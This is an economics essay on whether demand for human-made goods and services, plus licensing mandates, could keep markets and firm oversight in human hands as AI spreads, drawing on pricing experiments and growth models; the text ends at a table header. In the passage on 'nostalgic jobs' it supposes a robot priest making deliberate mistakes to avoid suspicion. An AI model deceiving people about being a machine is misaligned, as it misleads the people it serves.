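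Buyers can keep preferring human work but stop buying it as automated goods get cheaper. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20 more for a mug because it is handmade. If a handmade mug costs $30 and a machine-made one $15, she buys the handmade mug, because it costs only $15 more. If automation then cuts the price of the machine-made mug to $3, the handmade one costs $27 more and she no longer buys it, although her preference hasn't changed.

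### Handmade gifts

*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies of goods that could come from either a workshop or a factory. People found a product more attractive when its description said it was handmade, largely because they felt handmade things symbolically "contain love." The effect remained after the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride.

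The preference for handmade goods also depended on the occasion. People were more inclined to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant acquaintances. They paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product, so the premium may not extend to practical purchases such as water heaters.

Buyers did not have to know who made a handmade product to value it, according to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press summary of the research. But Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found in *The value of making producers personal* that people preferred a product, and would pay more for it, when the seller gave them personal information about its maker.

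Not everyone responds this way. In *Made with Love*, researchers at the Queensland University of Technology asked people to imagine buying a mug for a loved one, and told some that it was handmade and others that it was machine-made. The word "handmade" raised what people would pay only among those with less of a "doer" personality, meaning those less inclined to get on with things.

### The same work under two labels

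Researchers who study AI often show everyone the same picture or text and vary only the label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes several such experiments. In one, 565 people liked paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when the label said AI had generated them. In 13 others, with more than 3,000 people in total, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

How much people value human work also depends on what they compare it with. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as human-made more highly when they could compare it with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. A large supply of AI art could therefore make human art more valuable. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that knowing the source raised people's opinion of human work without lowering their opinion of AI work. *Comparative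 Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that people tended to favor human art when they had to choose between two works, and that ratings of single works detected this preference less reliably.

People can give ratings and opinions without spending any money, however. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but experiments in which people spend their own money have mostly found no such premium.

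Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half the readers knew this, and the other half believed Brown had written it. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw set the price, and readers whose offer was high enough had to pay it, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

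Readers who knew AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups offered almost the same amount, differing by only 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents, and were willing to type for almost the same time. Afterward, 37 percent said they would have paid more for human writing. Their reasons included meaning (81 percent), writers' livelihoods (64 percent) and ethical or environmental concerns about AI (33 percent). Even in this group, the AI label made no measurable difference to their offers.

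The readers were already halfway through a story and wanted to know how it ended, which may have mattered more to them than who wrote it. They also paid in private, and someone choosing a novel to give a friend or leave on the coffee table might care more about the author. But Lane, Pickard and Walker found a similar result in a 2025 laboratory experiment, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Their team's plan for a follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), nevertheless predicted that buyers would bid less for art prints and poetry mugs if they knew AI had created the picture or poem.

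### Computer games with a human designer

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question of oversight. Human designers told an AI coding agent what to change in a simple game, tested the result, and gave new instructions, three times in all. They wrote no code themselves, so in effect they oversaw automated work. The competing games came from an AI that gave the same agent a single instruction and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play each redesigned game instead of the basic version, and a random price again gave them a reason to answer honestly.

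In the first study, 296 people designed games and then bought one another's. They offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by AI and $0.37 for those designed by people. The researchers then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Their games drew higher offers than the amateurs' but lower offers than the AI's. Both groups had expected their games to beat the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

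Only some buyers knew who had designed each game. If buyers valued human direction for its own sake, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who knew. The lead was 6.8 cents among those who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third study, with 549 new buyers, it made no difference whether the human designer would receive the buyer's money.

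The experiment could have missed a modest premium, since the published figures are consistent with buyers valuing a human designer at up to about 7 cents, almost a fifth of the price of a human-designed game. The designers were also strangers to the buyers, who played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann note that familiarity between makers and buyers might produce a preference that a label does not. On the other hand, the AI designer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models would probably have a larger lead.

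### Advice, care and service

People seem to care more about dealing with a person when they receive a service, and one experiment tested this with real purchases. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either chatbots or employees phone more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to offer them loans. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those called by skilled staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

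The customers who knew the caller was a chatbot thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The sales undisclosed chatbots made suggest these customers were wrong about its competence, and people have since used better chatbots for years. So this premium may have depended largely on what customers believed about quality, and could already be much smaller.

The source seems to matter more when people want comfort. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI had written the replies, but people found them more supportive when they thought a person had written them. They felt less supported if they suspected the person had used AI. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Better writing cannot easily provide these if the reader thinks nobody feels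 anything.

In medicine, putting a person in charge of the AI may not restore trust. In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, attributed to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. A clinic that advertises human review of its AI's advice might earn little extra for it.

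People also prefer the machine for some services. In a 2025 experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied some 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. When applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. In San Francisco, the price-comparison company Obi found that a ride in a Waymo driverless taxi cost an average of $20.43 in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 for an Uber with a human driver. Waymo still had plenty of customers. Some riders like the privacy or the smooth driving, and others may have been paying for the novelty.

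A firm can also have reasons to use people that are unrelated to what customers want. James Choi and colleagues (2025) found that borrowers who were behind on their loans repaid less when an AI called them than when a person did, perhaps because a promise to a machine feels less binding. That gives the lender a reason to employ human callers.

### Concerts, chess, watches and 3D models

Audiences pay a great deal to see a performer in person. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour sold about 10 million tickets for roughly $2.1 billion, or around $200 each, to people who could stream the same songs for almost nothing. But digital performers can also fill an arena. More than two million people have seen ABBA Voyage in London, where a live band accompanies computer-generated versions of the four singers.

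Chess shows that people can stay interested in human performance long after machines surpass it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and ordinary software now beats every grandmaster. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Spectators want to see how people cope with pressure, which a machine cannot show them. Few other products are contests, however, and a company that needs its accounts done does not have this reason to prefer a person.

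Mechanical watches are a more doubtful example. They keep worse time than cheap quartz watches, but in 2023 they made up about a third of the watches Switzerland exported and more than four-fifths of their value. Buyers pay for craft, rarity and status. But machines cut most of the parts, so buyers pay extra for an old technology and a famous name at least as much as for human work.

Evidence from sales of digital goods is mixed. CGTrader sells 3D models to architects, game designers and video producers. Fortune (2026) reported that one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-generated, but that these accounted for only 2.6 percent of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026. On average, an AI-generated model therefore sold for less than half as much as a human-made one. Human-made models may have been better, and many had built up a reputation over years on the site.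 The figures show that buyers avoided AI-generated models, but not that they would pay extra for a person's work of the same quality.

By contrast, Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam found that after an image marketplace began to admit AI art, total sales rose and human creators fared worse, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Some collectors also seek out art made with AI. Christie's *Augmented Intelligence* sale (2025) raised $728,784, even though about 6,500 people had signed an open letter against it, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). Even widespread moral objection may not stop a sale, because an auction needs only a few willing bidders.

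### When buyers cannot tell who made it

A buyer cannot reliably pay more for human work without knowing which work is human. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones people had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed the answers of 11,123 people. The median reader got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

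Readers also tended to believe that people had made the pictures they liked. They attributed their favorite to a person 77 percent of the time, while other readers attributed the same pictures to a person only 55 percent of the time. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favorite and thought a person had made it. Someone who pays extra for art they believe is human-made may well be buying AI art.

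A premium for human work gives sellers a reason to pass off AI work as human, which can destroy the premium for everyone. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a portrait they knew a person had painted and $40 for one by AI. If they can't tell the two apart and half the portraits for sale are by AI, they will pay about $70. A painter who needs $80 to cover her time stops selling, which leaves a larger share of AI portraits and lowers the price further. Once every painter has left, portraits sell for $40. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars with hidden defects.

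Honest makers also suffer from suspicion. Reviewers on Amazon already speculate about whether AI wrote the books they buy, and authors can't easily prove them wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. They trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, which most online markets now contain.

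In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. A writer signs a statement that a person wrote the text, with minor exceptions such as spell-checking, and receives a logo that readers can check in a public database. At first only Guild members, who numbered about 15,000, could use the mark, and only on books with a single author. The Guild does not check manuscripts before granting the mark, so it relies on writers' honesty and their fear of legal trouble if someone exposes a false statement. Amazon requires people who publish through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated text, but it does not show readers those disclosures.

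Music platforms differ in how they handle AI-generated music. The streaming service Deezer uses software to detect and label fully AI-generated tracks, which made up about a third of its new uploads in November 2025. In a survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 percent could not tell such tracks from human ones. Deezer's software recognizes the output of known music generators, so it may miss songs that come from new generators or are only partly AI-made. Bandcamp, where fans buy directly from musicians, banned music made wholly or largely by AI in January 2026 and asks users to report suspected cases. Spotify lets artists state in a song's credits how they used AI but does not require them to. In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown gained more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its creators admitted that the music was made with AI.

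Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a digitally signed record of how it made or changed a picture. But many websites strip out these records, and most genuine pictures never had one. A photographer can also point a certified camera at a screen that shows an AI image. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its cameras' certificates after a user found a way to make one sign a picture it had not taken. Records of how a text was typed can also mislead, because a person can retype what an AI wrote.

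In-person services need much less proof that a human is doing the work, because buyers can see who is cutting their hair, giving them a massage or performing at a concert. This will hold at least until robots can pass for people. For most remote services, including therapy by video, buyers can already no longer tell by looking.

### Nostalgic jobs and the relational sector

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep only because others want a human to do it, even though machines could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs depend on three assumptions.

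The expectation that buyers will pay more for human work rests on three assumptions. The first is that people can tell human work from a machine's. They might not be able to if a robot priest played the part perfectly, or made a few deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. The second is that people will still prefer a human when the machine has an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs doubt this will always hold, since a well-designed artificial judge might be both more accurate and more humane. The third is that people will have enough income, from wages or investments, to pay one another for these services.

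The job of judges and lawmakers is to decide, so they are more like a firm's overseers than potters or singers are. But defendants do not pay extra for a human judge, because the law assigns them one. If people insist on human judges, they do so as citizens, not as buyers, so these jobs are better evidence for mandates than for a human premium.

The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about demand. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will have more money left for things whose value depends on the person who provides them. He calls these goods and services the "relational sector" and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. Part of their appeal is that not everyone can have them, and he thinks the wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy.

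Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more, apparently because they felt that AI could always produce another.

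That result is compatible with the lack of a premium for stories and games. A computer game is easy to copy whether a person or a machine designed it, so its human origin does not make it rare. The evidence for a premium is strongest for physical, rare or personal things, and weakest for digital goods sold in unlimited copies.

Imas's main business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store, and its chief executive says handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats have persuaded customers to stay longer. This is the company's own account of its strategy, and Starbucks changed several things at once. Another economist, Philip Trammell, replied to Imas that new machine-made products could keep drawing spending away from human services, as they have for centuries.

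### A human maker under an AI manager

Even a large premium for human work might do nothing to preserve human oversight of firms. Imas concedes that a tailor or teacher whom customers value personally may still be working for someone else's capital. The owner of that capital could be a company run by software.

A pottery that sells handmade mugs for $30 might spend $14 a mug on the potter, $6 on clay and firing, and $3 on a manager who approves the important decisions, which leaves a profit of $7. If software costing 10 cents a mug replaces the manager, the profit rises to $9.90, and the buyer still gets the handmade mug she paid for. A rival pottery run by software could charge $27.50 and earn $7.40. To keep its manager without earning less than the rival, the original pottery would need customers who pay about $3 extra for human management, on top of what they pay for a human potter.

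At Andon Labs' café and shop, people serve customers under an AI manager. Neither business has prospered, but nobody has shown that customers stayed away because they wanted a human manager. On a far larger scale, Uber's software assigns drivers and sets fares for billions of trips a year. Taxi passengers used to phone a human dispatcher, and few have paid extra to keep doing so. People still run Uber, but its customers' choices suggest that they care about the driver, the price and the wait, and hardly at all about who gives the driver instructions.

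Labels would not expose the change either. A publisher run entirely by software could sell a book with the "Human Authored" mark, since the mark concerns only the writing.

The premium for human work does support human oversight where the person doing the work also runs the business, as with a therapist in private practice or a chef who owns her restaurant. If customers come for the chef, a company that takes over the restaurant can't keep them without keeping her. But she could let software choose her suppliers, set her prices and negotiate her lease, leaving her little to decide except the menu, or she could sell the restaurant to an AI-run company and stay on as its chef.

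Buyers can care about who runs a firm when they hear enough about it. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues at Yale estimated in 2025 that Elon Musk's political activity had reduced Tesla's American sales by at least a million vehicles over two and a half years. In experiments published in 2018, Bhavya Mohan and colleagues found that people were less willing to buy from a retailer that paid its chief executive far more than its workers. But in both cases buyers disliked particular people or their pay, so a firm run by a program with no salary or political opinions might even have an advantage.

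Moral objections to AI could extend to AI managers, and a brand might advertise that people make its decisions. In 2025, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users threatened to leave. That summer the company still had 40 percent more daily users than a year earlier, though its management said the backlash had slowed growth somewhat.

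A café with an AI manager could test directly whether customers will pay a premium for human management. On randomly chosen days, it could appoint a person with real power to overrule the AI, announce this on a sign at the counter, and charge 5 percent more. If sales held up on those days, customers would be paying for human management. The test would cost little, but most cafés would need months of sales data to detect such a small difference.

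### Investors and business customers

Investors buy shares mainly for the return, and many have shown they will do without human judgment if it costs more than it earns. By the end of 2023, American index funds, which follow a fixed list of companies, held more money than funds whose managers pick the investments. People still supervise index funds, and the companies in them have human boards, so this is evidence only that many investors will not pay for decisions just because a person made them.

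Some investors insist on particular people. Private equity funds commonly agree to stop making new investments if a named manager leaves. Their investors are paying for that manager's skill and record, and would presumably accept a program with a better record. Shareholders might also pay less for unsupervised companies because they fear disasters, but that discount would fade if the disasters did not happen.

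Businesses buy most of the steel, freight, software and other intermediate goods that go into other products. Affection, status and the maker's story rarely matter to them. A carmaker's purchasing department, for example, has to justify paying more than the lowest reliable price for bolts. But business customers care a great deal about trust and how good they believe a product is. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after readers found invented references, and it disclosed that it had used AI. The government had paid for work it could rely on, and would probably have had little to complain about if the AI had made no mistakes.

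Business customers may value a supplier where a person has authority because they trust it more. A manufacturer with a $2 million order stuck at a port wants someone at the supplier who can change the schedule. An AI-run supplier could hire friendly account managers, but the customer would soon notice if they could not overrule the software. The manufacturer might pay more for a supplier whose staff can, or make that power a contractual requirement. But if the software rescheduled orders faster and more fairly than people did, the manufacturer would have little reason to do either.

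The premium that consumers pay for human work also does not reach far up the supply chain. A restaurant whose guests pay extra for a human chef still buys flour, electricity and card processing from whichever suppliers offer the best terms, and few of those guests will ask whether a person can overrule the software at the flour mill. Fair-trade labels show that a certificate can follow coffee beans from a farm to a shop, but someone has to inspect the farms, and shoppers have to care about them.

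## How large the protected markets could be and how long they could last

Markets are protected where the law requires a person or where buyers want one. Their size depends on whether one measures their share of jobs, of spending, or of the inputs everyone needs, such as energy, chips and food.

Protected markets' share of jobs can differ from their share of spending. If machines take over all other work, every remaining job will be in a protected market, even if those markets attract only 2 percent of spending. Farming is the reverse case, because everyone needs food but few people work in agriculture. It employed 2.25 million of 161.3 million American workers in 2024, or 1.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry*.

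Counting surviving firms can also mislead, because overseen firms could remain the most common kind of firm while doing little of the business. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) reports a similar pattern in American manufacturing and retail, where labor's share of income has fallen overall but risen at the typical firm. Large firms automated more tasks, and they account for most of the sales.

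### A rough estimate for the United States

The table gives estimated shares of jobs and spending in roles that a law or a human premium might protect. The job figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, which reports how many people in each occupation hold a government license, so licensed barbers count only once.

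| Group | Workers | Share of jobs | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a government license | 35.3 million | 21.6% | about 13% |
| Personal care workers without one | 2.8 million | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Arts, entertainment, sports and media workers without one | 3.2 million | 1.9% | 0.2% (live entertainment only) |
| Total | 41.3 million | about 25% | about 14% |

The 13 percent assumes that licensed workers earn average pay and that pay for labor is 60 percent of the economy, the figure Kulveit and colleagues use. It leaves out the buildings, drugs and equipment that customers also pay for. The other two spending figures cover everything customers paid in 2023. *Personal consumption expenditures*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' FRED database, puts personal care and clothing services at $214.6 billion, and FRED puts live entertainment other than sports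 at $50.3 billion. The table reduces both by the licensed share of workers in those fields. Total output was about $27.9 trillion, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025), which puts arts and culture at $1.17 trillion, or 4.2 percent of total output.

Crafts are not a separate category in the employment figures. Craft artists are counted in the arts group, but bespoke tailors and cabinetmakers are counted among 7.9 million production workers. If buyers wanted humans to do 5 percent of the unlicensed production jobs, the protected share of all jobs would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

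The estimate for licensed work is probably too high, because a license often limits which people may do a job without requiring that a person do it. About 1.9 million licensed workers are in transportation and moving, where driverless taxis already carry passengers. Counting only licensed health practitioners, educators, lawyers and protective workers such as police officers gives 14 million jobs, or 9 percent. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from an earlier year also imply that nearly a quarter of licensed workers have government jobs, which competition between firms does not directly threaten.

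Imas prefers a much broader count. He estimates that the relational sector, which includes education, care and hospitality, employs nearly 50 million people, or about 30 percent of American workers. But this total includes hospital billing clerks as well as nurses. All of these figures also count workers, few of whom could overrule their firm's important decisions, so the share of firms that would stay overseen by people could be far smaller.

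No official statistic measures the share of essential inputs that is protected, but it is probably close to zero. Only about 9 percent of farm, fishing and forestry workers hold a license, and a similar share of production workers do. Few customers ask who runs the power station or the chip factory. Nuclear plants are an exception because federal rules require licensed operators at the controls.

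### Why an expensive service can take more of the spending

Human work could become much more expensive than machine work and still take a growing share of spending. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in 1965, using the performing arts. Vincent points out in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* that a Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in 1800. If factories become more productive and raise wages, orchestras have to pay more too, or their musicians will leave for other jobs. Concert prices therefore rise even though the concerts haven't changed, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

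Suppose a carpenter makes ten stools a day, a barber gives ten haircuts, and both earn $200. Ignoring materials, a stool and a haircut each cost $20. New machines then let the carpenter make 100 stools a day, and wages everywhere rise to $1,000. A stool now costs $10 and a haircut $100. If people keep buying one haircut for every stool, haircuts rise from 50 to 91 percent of what they spend on the two. Nobody is poorer, because the pair now costs about a ninth of a day's pay instead of a fifth.

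The history of rich countries broadly fits this account. *The Interpersonal Economy* reports that American consumer spending on goods fell from 40 percent of GDP in 1950 to 25 percent just before COVID-19, while spending on services rose from 25 to 45 percent. The economist William Nordhaus tested the theory in 2006 and found strong support for it, according to IPPR's *Rethinking public sector productivity*. IPPR adds that the shift depends on how buyers respond to price, and that people do not cut back much on health care or education when these become more expensive.

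The barber's pay rose because he could have gone to work in the stool factory, but a fully automated factory would not compete for barbers. Haircuts would still become more expensive relative to stools if stools kept getting cheaper, but barbers might not get a raise.

Human services could take most of the spending even if fully automated firms produced nearly everything by volume. Coey (2025) notes that the output of fast-growing industries can become so abundant that its price and share of spending collapse. A large spending share for human services would therefore not mean that AI had changed little.

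### The spending share at different levels of substitution

The result depends on how readily buyers replace human work with machine work. Let s measure this. If human work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machine work, buyers purchase about s percent less of it relative to machine work. Spending is price times quantity, so spending on human work relative to machine work changes by a factor of

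(relative price)^(1 − s).

Suppose human work accounts for 20 percent of spending and machine work for 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. If human work then becomes ten times more expensive relative to machine work and s is 0.5, the ratio rises by a factor of about 3.16, to 0.79, so human work's share of spending rises to 44 percent.

| s | Human share at 10 times the relative price | At 100 times | Human work bought relative to machine work, at 10 times |
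|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 71% | 32% of the starting ratio |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.25% | 1% |

A protected market therefore grows as a share of spending only if s is below 1. Even then, people buy less human work relative to machine work.

There appears to be no published estimate of s for human and machine versions of the same service. Economists have instead studied how readily employers replace workers with machinery. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites two leading studies. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated a value of about 1.25. In 2021, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. In the example, a value of 1.25 would reduce the human share to 12 percent, and 0.6 would raise it to 39 percent. Neither study measured what buyers want, and both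 used data on machines that could not converse.

Forecasters are divided over the same question. *Don't write off human labor yet* contrasts Anton Korinek with David Autor. In Korinek's models, the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and wages eventually fall below subsistence, while Autor expects new kinds of work to keep replacing the old. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) notes that a constant labor share, which economists long took for granted, fits an elasticity of exactly 1.

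A single value of s also leaves out differences between products. The experiments on stories and computer games suggest that buyers switch easily, while people seeking comfort seem much less willing to. Suppose half of the human work in the example has an s of 0.5 and the other half an s of 2, and buyers weigh each half separately against machine work. After a tenfold price change, human work accounts for 29 percent of spending, but the share spent on the easily replaced half has fallen from 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

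The formula also ignores the effect of rising incomes. According to Imas, Diego Comin and colleagues found that changes in what people wanted as they grew richer explain more than three-quarters of past shifts between industries, while relative prices explain only about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The share of spending that goes to human work could therefore rise even if s were somewhat above 1, provided that buyers became richer.

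### Restrepo's model: people still work, but their share shrinks

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which people keep working and wages stay positive, but labor's share of income falls toward zero. He assumes that machines can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Growth cannot continue without "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and making decisions. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, can stay fixed while the economy grows. In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still help with it. Some supplementary work stays entirely human because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

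People still earn wages because each hour they work frees computing power for another use. But nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job. Suppose replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of computing power. If the economy has 100 units, labor's share of income is at most 50 percent. With 900 units it is at most 10 percent, and with 9,900 it is at most 1 percent. Total wages can stay the same throughout, since labor's share shrinks only because other income grows.

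Restrepo also shows that total wages end up no lower than in an economy without such machines. Otherwise, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. This holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy were also scarce, the zone might be unable to afford them. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so workers could still be worse off than they are today. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to keep wages below what the model predicts.

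The premise that matters most for protected markets is that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Restrepo asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world, knew her perfectly and never got tired. Thompson and colleagues reply that machines could hardly replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They concede that growth could still continue as long as machines can do enough of the other work.

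Work that only people can do would change labor's share if economic growth depended on it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy with one essential physical task that no machine can ever do, and labor keeps a constant share. The result depends on a production formula equivalent to s = 1, the value at which the share stays fixed in the table above.

A mild taste for human work could have an even larger effect. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell considers a person whose satisfaction is

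10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machine goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. With L fixed at 1, human work takes about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By then the buyer has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to her.

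Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero, mainly because machines will invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rival drinks multiplied. Things other than human labor, such as minerals and beaches, may also stay scarce, and rivals can always spend more on lawyers, weapons and advertising to outdo one another.

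Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, since nurses and teachers also sell human contact. He adds that today's rich can already buy almost anything a machine makes, yet spend heavily on human service. His evidence supports a sizable market for human work over the next few decades better than a permanent one, because today's rich cannot buy products that do not exist yet.

Labor's share of income is also a poor measure of oversight, because a firm can have almost no payroll and still be overseen by two people. Restrepo treats decision-making as one more kind of work for machines to take over. Catalini and colleagues respond to his model by arguing that the bottleneck is checking the machines' work. They argue that if machine work grows without enough human verification, some of its apparent output is worthless and damages the economy's capital. If they are right, overseers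 could stay valuable even as wages became a tiny part of income. But a firm would keep its overseers only if it bore enough of the damage from unchecked work itself.

### What would shrink or sustain protection over time

Musicians and waiters show how long people can keep jobs that machines could do. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the player piano dates from 1895, but more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. American restaurants began installing ordering tablets in 2013 and still employ about 1.9 million waiters. But the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their work once films had sound. A reader of the article calculated that the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown four and a half times.

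A widening price gap would put more pressure on such jobs, but buyers could lose interest even if human work were free. Forethought's essay points out that enjoying a service takes time. People who spend an evening watching an ordinary human comedian can't spend it on whatever machines offer, and the better that alternative is, the more enjoyment they give up. Human-made furniture similarly takes up room in the house that could hold something machine-made. The limit on time affects entertainment more than work that customers don't sit through, such as bookkeeping.

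Better imitation by machines would raise s itself. Buyers may pay much more for a human tutor if they notice a difference from a machine, but fewer will do so once the lessons feel the same. The human share of spending could therefore hold steady for years and then drop quickly, even if relative prices changed at a constant rate.

Tastes may also change between generations, though the direction is uncertain. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What jobs will AI replace?*, the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni says that consumers are becoming more comfortable with AI, but he thinks that as machines do more, people may increasingly want human work in things that express their identity. Generational change alone would be slow. If adults bought things for 60 years and every new adult were indifferent to human work, the share of buyers who care about it would fall by only a sixth in a decade. For tastes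 to change faster, existing buyers would have to change their minds, as many did about booking travel online.

Repealing mandates could have a larger effect, because licensed work makes up about 13 of the estimated 14 percentage points of spending. *What will remain for people to do* suggests that some tasks may stay human for moral reasons, and voters might defend human judges or doctors on those grounds whatever they cost. But if cost disease raised compulsory human services from 20 to 44 percent of spending, households and governments would have much more to gain by allowing machines to provide them. A mandate that covers a large share of spending may therefore be harder to defend than one that covers a few inexpensive roles.

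Protected markets also need customers with money. If wages fall, fewer of a barber's clients can pay from their earnings. People who sell human work can buy from one another, but they get back only part of what they spend. Suppose they spend a fifth of their income on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Each dollar that arrives from outside, whether from owners of computing power or from government benefits, supports only $1.25 of human work in total. The market would shrink if that outside money dwindled, however much people liked human service.

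The owners' spending might not be enough to keep everyone else employed. If 1 percent of households received nearly all the income, each would have to keep 99 other households busy, and a household can use only so many meals, lessons and massages in a day. Trammell adds that some of the rich compete for status through what they own instead of how many people serve them, and that the share of wealth held by these people will tend to grow. The Economic Innovation Group is more hopeful, because an economy made rich by AI could afford large transfers and wage subsidies, and people with more money tend to want more personal service. It calls redistribution a political problem, not an economic one, but if the owners also dominate politics, they may block it.

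### An overseen restaurant among automated suppliers

A chef might make every important decision in her own restaurant and have guests who come because of her. Fully automated firms could still sell her food and electricity, lend her money, insure the building and process her guests' card payments.

Suppose a restaurant owner takes in $1 million a year, spends $300,000 on food and keeps $50,000 as profit. If food prices rise by 17 percent and she cannot raise her own, her profit is gone. Her lender could require her to cut staff before it renews her loan. Her insurer could refuse to cover a wood-fired oven. She can turn down any of these terms and look for another firm, but she cannot make an automated firm explain or reverse its decision. If the other firms use similar software, they may offer the same terms.

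Restaurants have always depended on companies that chefs don't control, such as the electric company. Today a regulator can question that company's managers, and a court can order them to act, but a fully automated company would have no such managers. A chef surrounded by automated firms would control her menu, staff and opening hours, but very little outside her restaurant.

Restaurants also could not easily use their buying power to influence automated suppliers. If they boycotted an automated wholesaler, they would run out of food within days, while the wholesaler could wait or sell to hospitals and households. A handful of overseen wholesalers, banks or power grid operators could have more influence than 10,000 overseen restaurants, even if they employed fewer people.

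Mandates work best for local services, so a government could most easily require people to approve major decisions at its power grid or water company. It could also accept higher prices and require importers of food and chips to buy from producers overseen by people.

### Signs that protection is growing or failing

Some of these possibilities would show up in data before the outcome was clear.

| What to watch | Protection is growing if | Protection is failing if |
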